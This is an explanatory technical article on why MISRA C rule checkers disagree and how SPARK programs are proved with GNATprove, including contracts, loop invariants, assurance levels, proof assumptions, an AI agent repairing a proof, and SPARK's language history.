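This program reads `x`, which has no value, only if P finishes. It therefore breaks Rule 9.1 exactly when P halts, and a tool that was always right about Rule 9.1 would also solve the halting problem. Bagnara and colleagues use this construction for division by zero, and it works equally well for buffer overflows and other run-time errors. (A real computer has finite memory and so a finite number of states, but far too many for a tool to go through.)

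Although the proof shows that no tool can be right about every program, a tool can still be right about a particular one, such as the software in a brake controller, especially if the programmers keep the code simple.

In the current edition, 51 of the 201 rules are undecidable, going by the list in AdaCore's *MISRA C*, part of the manual for its CodeSonar analyser. The 2012 edition originally had 27 out of 143, according to Embedded Computing Design's *Does automated enforcement in static analysis provide all you need?*, and Bagnara and colleagues counted 37 out of 158 in 2022. Most of the increase since then comes from new rules on threads. Of the 22 mandatory rules, which allow no deviations, 16 are undecidable.

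### One file or the whole program

MISRA's second label shows how much code a tool has to examine to check a rule. A tool can check a "Single Translation Unit" rule one source file at a time, along with the files it includes, but it needs the whole program to check a "System" rule. For example, it can find a missing `default` branch in a `switch` statement by examining one file, but it has to compare all the files to find out whether two of them define the same global variable.

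Some decidable rules can only be checked against the whole program, so the check is only as reliable as the list of files given to the analyser. GrammaTech's *The Minefields of MISRA Coverage* warns that people routinely get this list wrong, and that including too many or too few files can cause both false positives and false negatives. GrammaTech was promoting CodeSonar at the time, but the article is unusually frank about the limits of such tools. It recommends taking the list from the build system, which needs the correct files to compile the product.

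Checking most undecidable rules requires analysing the whole program. In the 2012 edition, Rule 1.2 against language extensions was the only undecidable rule labelled as needing just a single file. Bagnara and colleagues argued that it should be a directive, because deciding whether an undocumented compiler feature counts as an extension takes human judgement. The 2025 edition classifies it as a directive.

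Teams can use the labels to plan when to run checks. MathWorks' *Coding Rule Subsets Checked Early in Analysis* describes a setting in its Polyspace analyser that checks only single-file rules and stops after the compilation phase. A team could run this on every change and run the slower analysis overnight.

### What a tool does when it cannot decide

When an analyser can't determine whether code breaks a rule, it can say nothing and risk missing a violation, issue a warning that may be false, or report the result as unknown. The following code, adapted from an example by MISRA, shows how tools that all support Rule 9.1 can disagree:

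```c
/* speed.c */
uint16_t current_speed(void)
{
    uint16_t speed;
    update(&speed);
    return speed;
}

/* sensor.c */
void update(uint16_t *p)
{
    if (sensor_ready()) {
        *p = read_sensor();
    }
}
```

Three vendors could all list Rule 9.1 as supported even though their tools handle this example differently. The first tool analyses only `speed.c`, and its developers assumed that a function which receives a variable's address will set the variable, since that is the usual reason for passing the address. It reports nothing, which is a false negative because `current_speed` returns whatever was in memory if the sensor is not ready. The second tool warns about every such call. It catches the fault, but would issue the same warning if `update` always set the variable. The third tool analyses both files and finds the condition, but may be unable to establish whether `sensor_ready`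 can ever return false, in which case it reports a possible violation.

Bagnara and colleagues reject the use in safety-related development of tools that miss violations (false negatives). They would prefer analysers to separate definite violations from cases the tool cannot decide, but several tools only give yes-or-no answers.

Makers of general bug-finding tools have commercial reasons to miss some bugs in order to avoid false alarms. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, written in 2009 by developers of the Coverity analyser, reports that users start to ignore a tool when more than about 30% of its warnings are false. Coverity aimed for less than 20% in its established checks, and usually accepted missed bugs when the alternative was more false alarms. By contrast, AbsInt's *Compliance matrices for Astrée and RuleChecker* promises no false negatives on rules about run-time behaviour if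 customers use RuleChecker together with Astrée, its sound analyser.

False alarms create extra work under MISRA's procedures. For each possible violation that the supplier leaves in the code, someone has to record why the code complies, and a qualified person has to approve the record. More thorough analysis reduces this work but takes longer. MISRA says that running times range from seconds to days, and that faster tools are more likely to produce false alarms.

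### Replacing an undecidable rule with a stricter one

A tool can avoid some of these difficulties by enforcing a stricter rule that is decidable, like Java's rule on local variables. For example, Rule 22.5 forbids a program to access the contents of a `FILE` object, which the C library uses to keep track of an open file. The rule is undecidable only because an access in code that never runs does not count as a violation. Bagnara and colleagues see no point in this exemption, since another rule bans unreachable code. A tool can instead report every access, whether or not the code ever runs.

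The simplest stricter version of Rule 9.1 is to set every local variable at its declaration. The GCC and Clang compilers can now do this automatically, with negligible, if any, loss of speed. This removes the undefined behaviour but may leave the mistake. With automatic initialisation to zero, `current_speed` would return 0 whenever the sensor was not ready, and a brake controller might treat the car as stopped.

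Bagnara and colleagues list the 37 undecidable rules of 2022 and identify a stricter version for 25 of them. They expect programmers to be able to follow 13 of these stricter versions with moderate effort at most, but expect the other 12 to be troublesome or seriously limiting. The rules with no stricter version include those against moving a pointer outside its array and against string functions that overrun their memory, two of the most dangerous faults in C. A project still needs an analyser that can track values through the program to check these rules.

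Testing can show that a program complies with two of the undecidable rules. If tests of the complete system execute every statement, the program has no unreachable code, as Rule 2.1 requires. If they also take every branch both ways, no condition is always true or always false, as Rule 14.3 requires.

Rule 2.2 is harder to check. It bans "dead code", which MISRA defines as operations that the program executes but that don't affect its behaviour. Proving compliance would require showing that deleting any combination of operations changes what the program does for some input. Bagnara and colleagues conclude that no tool, test or review can do this. They expect users either to claim compliance without realising they can't know it, or to raise a deviation saying they did their best. Rule 2.2 is still a required rule in the 2025 edition.

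### Other reasons why tools disagree

Analysers also disagree about decidable rules, sometimes because of the wording. In DO-178C, the aviation standard, "dead code" means code that cannot run, but MISRA's Rule 2.2 uses the term for code that does run. A tool developer who assumes the aviation meaning will check for the wrong thing. Directives are even more open to interpretation, and MISRA expects tools to differ on them.

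Whether code breaks a MISRA rule can depend on the compiler's integer sizes. Rule 7.2 requires the suffix `U` on every integer constant that C treats as unsigned. The constant `0x8000`, which is 32,768, fits in a 32-bit `int` and is therefore signed. A 16-bit `int` can hold at most 32,767, so there the constant is unsigned and breaks the rule without the suffix. An analyser set up for a desktop computer will miss this violation in code for a small microcontroller. MISRA therefore tells users to match the analyser's integer sizes and language version to the compiler's. They also have to tell the analyser about any Boolean type the project has defined.

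Compilers also accept code that is not standard C. Coverity's developers found that embedded compilers had especially many extensions, and that customers often kept decades-old compilers because changing them would require costly recertification. An analyser that does not recognise an extension may reject the file or skip part of it, and so miss any violations in the code it has not read. If the extension is in a header file that every source file includes, the analyser may fail on the whole program.

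Upgrading a tool can also change its results. One Coverity customer had fixed about half of 2,400 reported errors when it upgraded, and the new version reported 3,600. The manager was furious, partly because the old version had missed so many errors. Under MISRA's procedures, the records behind the enforcement plan at least make it possible to explain such an increase.

### Comparisons of MISRA checkers

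Few people have published results from running several MISRA checkers on the same code, and none of the comparisons below gives an agreement rate for the whole set of rules. Buchatskiy, Churkin and colleagues (2023) note in *Checking programs for compliance with MISRA C standard using the Clang framework* that commercial licences restrict how people may use the tools and make independent evaluation difficult.

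Buchatskiy and colleagues built checkers on the open-source Clang compiler and compared them with Cppcheck, a popular free analyser. One test program was coreJSON, a small library whose developers already checked it against MISRA C with Coverity. The Clang-based checkers reported seven violations, all of them real. Cppcheck missed all seven and issued 20 warnings, all false. Coverity had also missed violations of three rules, two of them decidable. The library's developers corrected the code after hearing about the violations.

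The other test program was zlib, a widely used compression library that was not written to MISRA rules. The table shows the number of reports for the five rules on which the tools differed.

| Rule | Subject | Clang-based checkers | Cppcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | Missing `U` on unsigned constants | 1,172 | 61 |
| 10.3 | Assignment to a narrower or different kind of type | 98 | 20 |
| 12.3 | Use of the comma operator | 26 | 30 (24 false) |
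| 15.7 | `else if` without a final `else` | 15 | 11 |
| 16.3 | `switch` branch without a proper ending | 38 | 13 |

If all the Clang-based reports are correct, Cppcheck found 111 of 1,349 violations, or about 8%. All five rules are decidable, so the differences come from the quality of the tools. For example, Cppcheck treated the commas in a list of variable declarations as comma operators. But the 8% applies only to rules on which the tools disagreed, and Buchatskiy and colleagues were testing their own product against a free one. They checked a sample of their zlib reports by hand and found no false positives, but that check could not measure how many violations their checkers missed.

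For *The Challenge of Using C in Safety-Critical Applications* (2018), Newton and Aschbacher wrote four short programs with deliberate faults and ran nine tools on them, including a leading commercial MISRA checker that they do not name. The MISRA checker reported nothing on three of the programs. On the fourth, in which threads interfere with one another's data, it gave two messages, neither about the interference. The other tools mostly reported nothing or minor style issues.

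This is weak evidence about what MISRA checkers can do, because the paper covers only four programs and goes on to argue for Rust. The first program, as printed, also adds 2,048 to a pointer, which Rule 18.4 advises against. That rule is decidable, so a checker with the rule switched on should have reported it. The checker may have analysed different code, since the paper says the printed version was modified for illustration, or it may have been run with advisory rules switched off.

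### Claims of coverage

Vendors advertise the share of rules that their tools "cover", but there is no agreed definition of coverage. Klocwork's *MISRA C:2023 enforcement* claims coverage of 193 of 200 enforceable guidelines, or 96%. It leaves 21 guidelines out of the total, the same as the number of directives in that edition, so it appears to count every undecidable rule as enforceable. Qt claims that its Axivion checker covers all "automatically testable" rules, so the percentage of all rules covered depends on which ones count as testable.

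MathWorks' *Undecidable MISRA C:2012 Rules and Directives Supported by Polyspace Bug Finder* lists 44 of 51 undecidable rules as supported, but says that the tool shows only some of the possible violations. The total is the same in the 2025 edition, although one rule has left the list and another has joined it. All seven unsupported rules concern threads or atomic variables, which threads use to share data safely. The supported rules include Rule 2.2, for which nobody can prove compliance.

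Counting the rules a tool covers also gives each rule the same weight. Rule 1.3 forbids all undefined behaviour, including 65 kinds that no other MISRA rule covered when GrammaTech wrote its article. It was then one of 143 rules, but GrammaTech estimated that violations of it accounted for perhaps half of the really unpleasant failures in C programs. A vendor can still claim to cover the rule if its tool detects only a few kinds of undefined behaviour. GrammaTech advises trying tools on the project's own code, since vendors can exaggerate their coverage without penalty.

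### Tool qualification

Safety standards address the risk of faulty tools through tool qualification, in which a project gathers evidence that a tool is dependable enough for its job. MISRA notes that ISO 26262, DO-178 and the general industrial standard IEC 61508 require this for compilers and static analysers in some situations. Qualification matters most when nobody will check the tool's results by other means. For example, if a project stops reviewing code for a certain violation because it trusts the checker, any instance the checker misses may end up in the product.

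Under DO-178C, a tool that can only miss errors, such as a MISRA checker, generally needs less evidence that it works correctly than one that can introduce errors into the aircraft's software, such as a code generator. ISO 26262 requires the developer to assess whether a tool malfunction could introduce an error or leave one undetected, and how likely someone is to notice the malfunction.

MISRA says the vendor should ideally supply most of the evidence. The vendor should run validation tests, follow a recognised quality system, and tell customers about known faults. Faults reported over the previous six to twelve months indicate how stable the tool is. If the vendor can't provide enough evidence, the developer has to test the tool, and can use MISRA's public example suite to do so. Buchatskiy and colleagues ran both tools on the suite's examples for the mandatory rules, and only Cppcheck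 produced false positives.

MISRA acknowledges that such tests establish only a basic level of performance. A test file for Rule 9.1 might declare a variable and return it on the next line. The tool that analyses one file at a time would pass that test but still miss the fault in `current_speed`.

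## Writing and proving a SPARK program

A SPARK programmer writes ranges and contracts into the program, and GNATprove tries to prove that the code respects them. These ranges and contracts supply much of the information about variables' possible values that a MISRA checker has to infer from C code alone. The programmer starts with the types and contracts, then runs flow analysis and the provers, and fixes the problems they report.

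Binary search is a useful example because the obvious way to write it can overflow. It finds a value in a sorted array by comparing it with the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating this with the other half. The obvious formula for the middle position is `(Low + High) / 2`. If `Low` is 2,000,000,000 and `High` is 2,100,000,000, the sum is 4,100,000,000, which exceeds the largest 32-bit signed integer, 2,147,483,647, even though the midpoint, 2,050,000,000, would fit. In C this overflow is undefined behaviour, yet the formula complies with MISRA's essential type rules because all the operands are signed integers. Ada normally checks for overflow while the program runs and raises an exception, an error signal that interrupts the calculation. That is safer than undefined behaviour, but the interruption is still a problem in software that must keep running,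 such as a brake controller.

### Types and contracts

```ada
subtype Index is Integer range 1 .. 2_100_000_000;

function Midpoint (Low, High : Index) return Index with
  Pre  => Low <= High,
  Post => Midpoint'Result in Low .. High;

function Midpoint (Low, High : Index) return Index is
begin
   return (Low + High) / 2;
end Midpoint;
```

The first line limits `Index` to numbers from 1 to 2,100,000,000. Arrays in Ada can start at any index, so even a ten-element array could have indexes this large. Narrow ranges make proofs easier. If the limit were 1,000,000,000, no sum of two indexes could exceed 2,000,000,000, and the formula would be safe as it stands.

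The precondition, written after `Pre`, must be true whenever another routine calls `Midpoint`. The postcondition, written after `Post`, must be true when `Midpoint` returns. GNATprove assumes the precondition when it checks the function's body, and tries to prove it at each call. For example, a program in IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Handout* (2019) twice calls a procedure that replaces one character of a five-character string. GNATprove proves the precondition for the call with index 2 and flags the call with index 10.

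Contracts can also state which global variables a routine uses and which inputs may affect each output. *Verification with Spark* (Jackson, 2023) gives the example of a procedure that swaps `X` and `Y`. Its contract is `Depends => (X => Y, Y => X)`, which means that the new value of each variable depends only on the old value of the other.

### Flow analysis

GNATprove performs two analyses, flow analysis and proof. Flow analysis checks that the program never reads a variable before setting it, and that data moves only as the contracts allow. AdaCore's *SPARK Tutorial* gives the example of a search function that returns a record, a group of variables under one name. Flow analysis reports that if the function doesn't find the value, it sets the field `Found` to false but returns the record with another part still unset.

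Flow analysis follows paths through the code but ignores the values of variables. It would therefore give a false alarm on a SPARK translation of the earlier C function with two `if (sensor_ok)` tests. It accepts `Midpoint` because the overflow there depends on values.

### From code to proof obligations

GNATprove then generates proof obligations for each operation that could fail at run time and for each contract. The obligation for the addition in `Midpoint` amounts to this:

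```text
Assume:  1 <= Low  <= 2,100,000,000
         1 <= High <= 2,100,000,000
         Low <= High
Prove:   -2,147,483,648 <= Low + High <= 2,147,483,647
```

*The GNATprove tool for SPARK and other similar tools* (Jackson, 2023) says that SPARK is so complicated that generating such formulas directly from it would take a huge amount of work. So GNATprove first translates the program into a smaller language, WhyML, in which the type ranges become explicit assumptions. A tool named Why3 then computes the formulas.

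The usual method works backwards from the condition that has to hold. *Hoare Logic and Verification Condition Generation Continued* (Pereira, Proença and Tovar, 2021) gives the rules. At an assignment, the tool replaces the variable in the condition with the expression assigned to it. For example, if `Mid <= High` must be true after `Mid := (Low + High) / 2`, then `(Low + High) / 2 <= High` must be true before it. An `if` statement produces one condition for each branch. At the start of the routine, the resulting formula has to follow from the precondition and the type ranges.

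GNATprove passes the formulas to up to three automatic provers: cvc5, Z3 and Alt-Ergo. A prover takes the assumptions, adds the negation of the conclusion, and searches for values that satisfy all of them. If it shows that no such values exist, it has proved the obligation. Real obligations are much longer than the one above. SMT-LIB, a public collection of test problems for provers, includes an overflow check from a SPARK program that is about 12 kilobytes long and contains 39 assertions.

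For `Midpoint`, the values 2,000,000,000 and 2,100,000,000 satisfy the assumptions but violate the conclusion. The obligation is false, so no prover can prove it. GNATprove reports `overflow check might fail` at that line and may add a counterexample, a set of values for which the check fails. Gobra, a verifier for Go, also flags this formula in a binary search, according to the Viper Project's *Overflow Checking*.

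### Repairing the midpoint

The usual repair is to add half the distance to `Low`:

```ada
return Low + (High - Low) / 2;
```

The difference `High - Low` lies between 0 and 2,099,999,999, so the subtraction cannot overflow. Half the difference is never more than the whole, so adding it to `Low` gives at most `High`, which fits. The result is also at least `Low`, so the postcondition holds. For the two large indexes, the function computes a difference of 100,000,000, halves it to 50,000,000, and adds that to `Low` to get 2,050,000,000. Gobra accepts this version too.

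The programmer could have changed the contract instead. The obvious precondition, `Low + High <= Integer'Last` (where `Integer'Last` is the largest integer), can itself overflow. AdaCore's *Overflow Modes* explains that contracts use the same arithmetic as the code by default. Writing `Low <= Integer'Last - High` avoids this, and the original formula would then be provable. But every caller would have to keep its indexes small enough, so the search would no longer work on arrays with large indexes. AdaCore warns against changing a program merely to get fewer messages.

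### Adding the search

```ada
type Int_Array is array (Index range <>) of Integer;

function Sorted (A : Int_Array) return Boolean is
  (for all J in A'Range => (for all K in J .. A'Last => A (J) <= A (K)));

function Search (A : Int_Array; Value : Integer) return Natural with
  Pre  => Sorted (A),
  Post => (if Search'Result in A'Range then Value = A (Search'Result)
           else (for all K in A'Range => A (K) /= Value));

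function Search (A : Int_Array; Value : Integer) return Natural is
   Left, Right, Mid : Index;
begin
   if A'Length = 0 or else A (A'First) > Value or else A (A'Last) < Value then
      return 0;
   end if;
   Left  := A'First;
   Right := A'Last;
   while Left <= Right loop
      --  loop invariants go here
      Mid := Midpoint (Left, Right);
      if A (Mid) < Value then
         Left := Mid + 1;
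      elsif A (Mid) > Value then
         Right := Mid - 1;
      else
         return Mid;
      end if;
   end loop;
   return 0;
end Search;
```

The postcondition requires that either the result is a position in the array that holds the value, or the result lies outside the array and the value is nowhere in it.

GNATprove uses modular proof, checking each routine against the contracts of the routines it calls rather than their bodies. When it checks `Search`, it proves that `Left <= Right` before the call to `Midpoint`, which the loop's test ensures, and then assumes that the result lies between `Left` and `Right`. If `Midpoint` had no postcondition, the provers would have to allow for `Mid` being any `Index`, and they could not prove that `A (Mid)` stays inside the array. Jackson gives a simpler example, a procedure that calls `Increment` twice. GNATprove can prove the second call safe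 only if the contract of `Increment` specifies that it adds exactly one.

Modular proof keeps the obligations small. The programmer can also rewrite the body of `Midpoint` without affecting the proof of `Search`, as long as the contract stays the same. The price is that contracts have to contain everything callers need. `Search` always returns 0 when it finds nothing, but its postcondition allows any number outside the array. If a caller treats every result except 0 as a valid position, GNATprove will report a possible index error in the caller until somebody strengthens the postcondition. (Small private routines without contracts are an exception, since GNATprove can often analyse them as part of the caller.)

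### Loop invariants

A loop can run any number of times, so the provers cannot check each path separately. GNATprove can unroll simple loops of fewer than 20 iterations, treating them as a sequence of statements. For other loops, the programmer must supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time execution reaches it. GNATprove proves that the invariant holds in the first iteration, and that if it holds in one iteration it also holds in the next. As Jackson points out, this is much like mathematical induction. For variables that the loop changes, the provers can use little beyond the invariant and the type ranges.

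AdaCore's *How to Write Loop Invariants* develops the invariants for a nearly identical search, which calculates the midpoint in place. Without any invariant, GNATprove reports that the array index might be out of bounds and that the postcondition might fail. To solve the first problem, AdaCore adds an invariant that `Left` and `Right` stay within the array. The invariant holds because the function has already returned if the value is smaller than the first element or larger than the last.

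The postcondition is harder. GNATprove narrows a failure down to the smallest part it cannot prove, as Moy (2021), in *How the Analyzer can Help the User Help the Analyzer*, describes. Here it points to the claim that no element equals the value. AdaCore first adds invariants that the element just before `Left` is too small and the one just after `Right` is too large. In a sorted array this implies that the value cannot be anywhere outside `Left .. Right`, but the provers still fail, with a limit of 60 seconds. They succeed once the invariants say so for every element:

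```ada
pragma Loop_Invariant (Right in A'Range and Left in A'Range);
pragma Loop_Invariant
  (for all K in A'Range => (if K < Left then A (K) < Value));
pragma Loop_Invariant
  (for all K in A'Range => (if K > Right then A (K) > Value));
pragma Loop_Variant (Increases => Left, Decreases => Right);
```

If the loop ends without finding the value, `Left` is greater than `Right`. Every position is then before `Left` or after `Right`, so the value is not in the array. The last line, the loop variant, proves that the loop ends, because each iteration either increases `Left` or leaves it unchanged and decreases `Right`.

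A loop that changes an array usually also needs an invariant about the elements it has not changed. GNATprove can generate this invariant in simple cases. In other cases the programmer has to write it, and AdaCore says programmers very often forget to because it looks obvious.

### Reading a failed proof

AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* gives six possible reasons for a failed proof. The code may be wrong, the assertion may be wrong, or a contract or invariant may be missing. GNATprove may not model a language feature precisely enough, the provers may have run out of time, or they may be unable to do the proof at all.

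When GNATprove cannot prove a check, AdaCore advises programmers to first run the code on representative inputs with all checks and assertions switched on, because a failing test quickly shows that the code or an assertion is wrong. They should then look for missing contracts and invariants, and only after that give the provers more time. GNATprove has five effort settings, from 0, which uses one prover with a limit of one second, to 4, which uses three provers with a limit of one minute each. More time may help if the message shows that the provers reached their time limit, but not if it shows that they gave up.

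Provers usually have trouble with division and floating-point arithmetic, but they sometimes fail on much simpler code. In the forum thread *Gnatprove question about overflow check (lower bound might fail)*, a programmer's function performs eight tests and adds one to a counter for each one that passes. The counter can never exceed 8, but GNATprove could not rule out an overflow in the last three additions.

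Programmers can often help the provers by adding intermediate assertions, which divide a long argument into shorter steps. They can also call a lemma, a general fact with its own proof, such as a rule about multiplication. Variables and routines written only for the proof are called ghost code. GNATprove checks that ghost code cannot affect the program's results, and the compiler normally leaves it out.

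An unproved check can also hide problems in later checks. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* explains that GNATprove assumes each check has succeeded when it analyses the code after it. If a program makes the same assertion twice in a row and the first is unproved, GNATprove still reports the second as proved. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses the first message as a false alarm therefore gets no warning about the second assertion.

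Most checks need no such work. According to AdaCore, GNATprove typically proves 95% to 98% of run-time checks automatically. In a sample report in AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output*, flow analysis settled 1,201 of 2,025 checks of all kinds, the provers settled 805, and the programmers justified the other 19 by hand. By default, GNATprove reports success to the build system even if checks remain unproved, according to AdaCore's *How to Run GNATprove*, so a team that wants to block unproved code automatically has to change a setting.

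### The five assurance levels

AdaCore distinguishes five levels of assurance, each of which includes the ones before it.

| Level | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code uses only features that SPARK permits | Nearly everything, including unset variables |
| Bronze | No reads of unset variables; no unintended use of global variables | `(Low + High) / 2` can overflow |
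| Silver | Absence of run-time errors, except running out of memory | `Midpoint` can return any valid index |
| Gold | Chosen properties, such as a midpoint between `Low` and `High` | Anything the contracts leave out |
| Platinum | The code meets its full functional requirements, written as contracts | The requirements themselves; properties outside them, such as speed |

Once a team has reached Silver, it can safely compile the program without run-time checks, which usually add about 10% to the running time.

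GNATprove runs the same way for Silver, Gold and Platinum. The levels differ in their contracts, so a customer has to read the contracts to judge a claim of Gold. If `Midpoint` always returned `Low`, it would still satisfy its postcondition, and `Search` would still return correct results. But in a sorted array of 100 million elements, `Search` could take 100 million steps instead of at most 27, and GNATprove would not report anything.

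Platinum is rare because of the extra work it takes. In *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness*, Chapman and colleagues report that a library of red-black trees, a structure for keeping data sorted, had contracts twice the size of its code and ghost code five times the size. For a library that calculates with very large integers, the contracts were only a tenth the size of the code, but the ghost code was again five times as large.

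### What every proof takes for granted

A proof shows that the code meets its contracts, but the contracts can be wrong. They can omit a requirement or contradict themselves. If the precondition of `Midpoint` were `Low < High and High < Low`, no values would satisfy it, and GNATprove would prove even the formula that overflows. It would fail to prove the precondition at any call from SPARK code, but it would not check calls from C. GNATprove has an optional check for contradictions, but it does not find all of them.

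GNATprove analyses source code, so a compiler fault can still put an error into the finished program. The compiler must also use the same settings as the analysis. If GNATprove cannot determine the target processor's integer sizes, it issues a warning and uses those of the computer it is running on. As with a MISRA checker, results for the wrong integer sizes may not apply to the product.

The proof also assumes that the hardware works as specified. For example, the processor must follow the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic, and someone has to show separately that there is enough memory. When a program reads a sensor through a fixed memory address, GNATprove normally assumes that the value is within the range of its type. If a faulty sensor can supply other values, the programmer has to declare this and test for it.

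Code in full Ada, C or assembly language must meet the preconditions of the SPARK routines it calls and fulfil any contracts that the SPARK code relies on. If a C program passes an unsorted array to `Search`, the function may report that a value is missing when it is there. Teams can look for such mistakes by enabling contract checks during testing. These checks can be slow: checking `Sorted` as written takes about 500,000 comparisons for an array of 1,000 elements, while the search examines about ten elements.

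Kanig, Chapman and colleagues point out that teams almost never prove a whole program, so nearly every project has such assumptions to check. AdaCore publishes a complete list of GNATprove's assumptions. In *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions*, NVIDIA matches each of them to a step in its development process. Someone also has to review any code that programmers exempt from proof with `SPARK_Mode => Off` and any facts they assert with `pragma Assume`. The provers may also contain faults.

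### Keeping proofs working

A proof can stop working even though nobody has changed the code. Provers use heuristics (rules of thumb for what to try next), and a new version of a prover may use different ones. Chapman and colleagues explain that in programs with a lot of ghost code, often only one prover can prove a given obligation, so no other prover can take over if its new version fails. Small changes to the program can also break a proof.

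A proof that succeeds once can time out on a slower or busier computer. For repeatable results, AdaCore recommends limiting the number of reasoning steps instead of the running time. GNATprove also records which prover succeeded on each check, so a team can replay the proofs later. If the prover is no longer installed, GNATprove issues a warning but still marks the check as proved.

*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes how an AI agent repaired a broken proof. Seven years earlier, Ochem, AdaCore's chief product officer, had proved some routines that move data securely between areas of memory. The code was still correct, but the latest prover could no longer prove it. Ochem expected to spend several days finding the failed checks, trying longer time limits and adjusting assertions. He gave the agent the code, the tools and his original blog post, and after some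 discussion of strategy it repaired the proof in about an hour. He then had it simplify the proof, which lowered the prover setting from 4 to 2 and the time limit from 600 seconds to 120. Running the provers took most of the time.

This is a single case, reported by the vendor, and the task suited an AI agent. The code already contained its specification and much of the reasoning for the proof, and the agent could run GNATprove after every change to see what still failed. Ochem notes that a team would still have to check the compiled code, its behaviour at run time and the possibility of prover faults. The team should also compare the contracts before and after, since weakening a postcondition can make a failed proof succeed. A repair like this one should only need to change assertions and ghost code, and a reviewer should check those changes for any new facts that GNATprove accepts without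 proof.

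## How SPARK grew from SPARK 83 to ownership-based pointers

The first version of SPARK would have rejected the `Search` function above, because it allowed only one `return` statement per function, at the end. It also excluded recursion, exceptions, concurrent tasks and pointers. Current SPARK allows all of these under certain conditions, so a claim that SPARK forbids something may be true only of an older version.

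### SPARK 83

The Southampton group's first subset was SPADE-Pascal. The group removed features of Pascal that were dangerous or too hard to analyse, such as passing a procedure as a parameter, and added formal comments, called annotations, to deal with the remaining problems. Ada was too large for this approach, and its flaws were less well understood. Bernard Carré and Trevor Jennings, who produced the first SPARK with sponsorship from the Ministry of Defence, instead started with the part of Ada that resembles Pascal. They then added the features that large programs need most, chiefly packages, which are modules that can hide their data from the rest of the program. The designers thought C was too insecure to justify looking for a safe subset, though MISRA published its first rules for C ten years later.

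Altran Praxis' *SPARK* (2011) reprints the original reasons for leaving out the rest of Ada:

| Excluded from SPARK 83 | Main reasons |
|---|---|
| Tasks | No satisfactory formal definition; very complex interactions |
| Exceptions | Proving that no exception occurs is easier than proving that every handler responds correctly |
| Generics (templates for routines and packages) | Each use of the template needs its own proof anyway |
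| Pointers | Aliasing; unpredictable memory use |
| Recursion, arrays sized at run time | Unpredictable memory use; compiled code is harder to check |
| Side effects in functions | Tools could not analyse each routine separately |
| `goto`, early `return` | Analysis is easier if every loop has a single entry and routines have a simple structure |
| Overloading (several routines with one name) | Confuses programmers and complicates proof |

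SPARK 83 banned giving a variable an initial value in its declaration, although doing so is the simplest way to comply with MISRA's Rule 9.1. The designers argued that programmers would often write a meaningless value there, and that flow analysis could then no longer detect that they had forgotten to set the variable properly.

The designers excluded some features for reasons that had little to do with proving source code. They did not trust compilers, so they wanted engineers to be able to check the compiled program against the source. That requires a simple correspondence between variables and memory addresses, which recursion and dynamic allocation prevent. They also rejected features that would complicate the language's formal definition, because they considered its length and difficulty a good guide to how hard programs are to reason about.

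A programmer who needed an excluded feature could put it in a separate routine and mark the body with a `hide` annotation. The analysis tool of the time, the Examiner, then issued a warning, skipped the body and relied on the routine's other annotations. The designers asked readers to understand "less dangerous" wherever they had written "safe subset".

SPARK's developers relaxed several exclusions over the next two decades. In 2002 they added object types, but without dynamic dispatch, in which the program chooses at run time which version of a routine to call. They added tasks in 2003, once the Ravenscar profile offered a form of concurrency with predictable behaviour. They added generics in 2011.

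### The 2014 redesign

Until 2014, SPARK's contracts were comments that an Ada compiler ignored. A procedure that adds a number to a running total might have looked like this:

```ada
procedure Add (X : in Integer);
--# global in out Total;
--# derives Total from Total, X;
```

Ada 2012 made preconditions and postconditions part of Ada itself. SPARK's developers adopted them and restarted the language design under the name SPARK 2014. The same contract now uses Ada's own syntax for attaching properties to a declaration:

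```ada
procedure Add (X : in Integer) with
  Global  => (In_Out => Total),
  Depends => (Total => (Total, X));
```

This change also lets programmers check contracts during tests. According to AdaCore's *Introduction* to the SPARK reference manual, when an assertion fails in a test, the error is in the assertion about as often as in the code.

In *Boundaries of Formal Program Verification*, Moy explains that the old SPARK had its own grammar and so many restrictions that its developers found it very hard to show any benefit to newcomers who had not yet committed to it. SPARK 2014 reversed the way the subset was chosen, excluding only features that made formal analysis impossible. At first, these still included pointers and exception handlers. Recursion, early `return` and arrays sized at run time became legal, as did `goto`, provided that it jumps forwards, which MISRA C also requires.

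Under the old rules, a whole program was SPARK except for the bodies programmers had hidden. Now no code is SPARK by default, and programmers use `SPARK_Mode` to mark the parts they want to analyse. They can mark a package's interface and leave its body in ordinary Ada, so a company with a large Ada program can start with one package. The team then has to check for itself that the body fulfils the interface's contracts, as it does with C code called from SPARK.

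### Later additions

SPARK 2014 initially lacked object orientation and concurrency, although its predecessor had limited forms of both. The table's dates for the first four additions come from Moy's *SPARK Language*, and those for the last two come from AdaCore's releases.

| Date or release | Addition | New obligation |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Object orientation | A routine that replaces an inherited one must respect the inherited contract |
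| 2016 | Concurrency | Tasks must follow the Ravenscar profile |
| 2017 | Type invariants | A stated property must hold for every value of the type outside its own package |
| 2019–2020 | Pointers | Programs must follow the ownership policy |
| Release 24 (announced in 2023) | Exception handling | Procedures must declare which exceptions they can pass to their callers |
| Release 25 | Functions with side effects | Programmers must mark them and may call them only in assignments |

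SPARK's rule for object orientation requires every overriding version of a routine to accept whatever the original accepts and guarantee whatever the original guarantees. GNATprove can therefore check a dynamically dispatched call against the original's contract, even when it cannot determine which version will run.

Support for exceptions took longer. Before release 24, a SPARK program could contain a raise statement only if GNATprove could prove it unreachable. As AdaCore's *SPARK, Beyond Normal Termination* (2023) points out, this hardly works for file operations, since no practical precondition can rule out every failure of a file system. A procedure can now declare the exceptions it may raise in a contract named `Exceptional_Cases`. For example, a procedure that converts text to a number might declare that it raises `Empty_Input` only if the text is empty. A caller can then handle the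 exception or declare it in its own contract. Otherwise, GNATprove has to prove that the text passed by the caller is never empty.

The designers' original objection still applies to run-time errors. Under the rules in AdaCore's *Exceptions*, a handler can catch only exceptions that the program raises explicitly, so a programmer cannot divide by a number that might be zero and rely on the handler to catch the error.

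SPARK used to ban functions with side effects, but now allows them with restrictions on where they can be called. Brosgol and Rogers describe a function that adds one to a counter and returns the new value. If the counter starts at 0 and a program subtracts the result of one call from the result of another in a single expression, the answer is -1 or 1, because Ada does not specify which call comes first. According to AdaCore's *SPARK 25 Release Notes*, a call may now appear if it is the entire right-hand side of an assignment. The programmer therefore has to store the two results in separate statements before subtracting them, which fixes the order of the calls.

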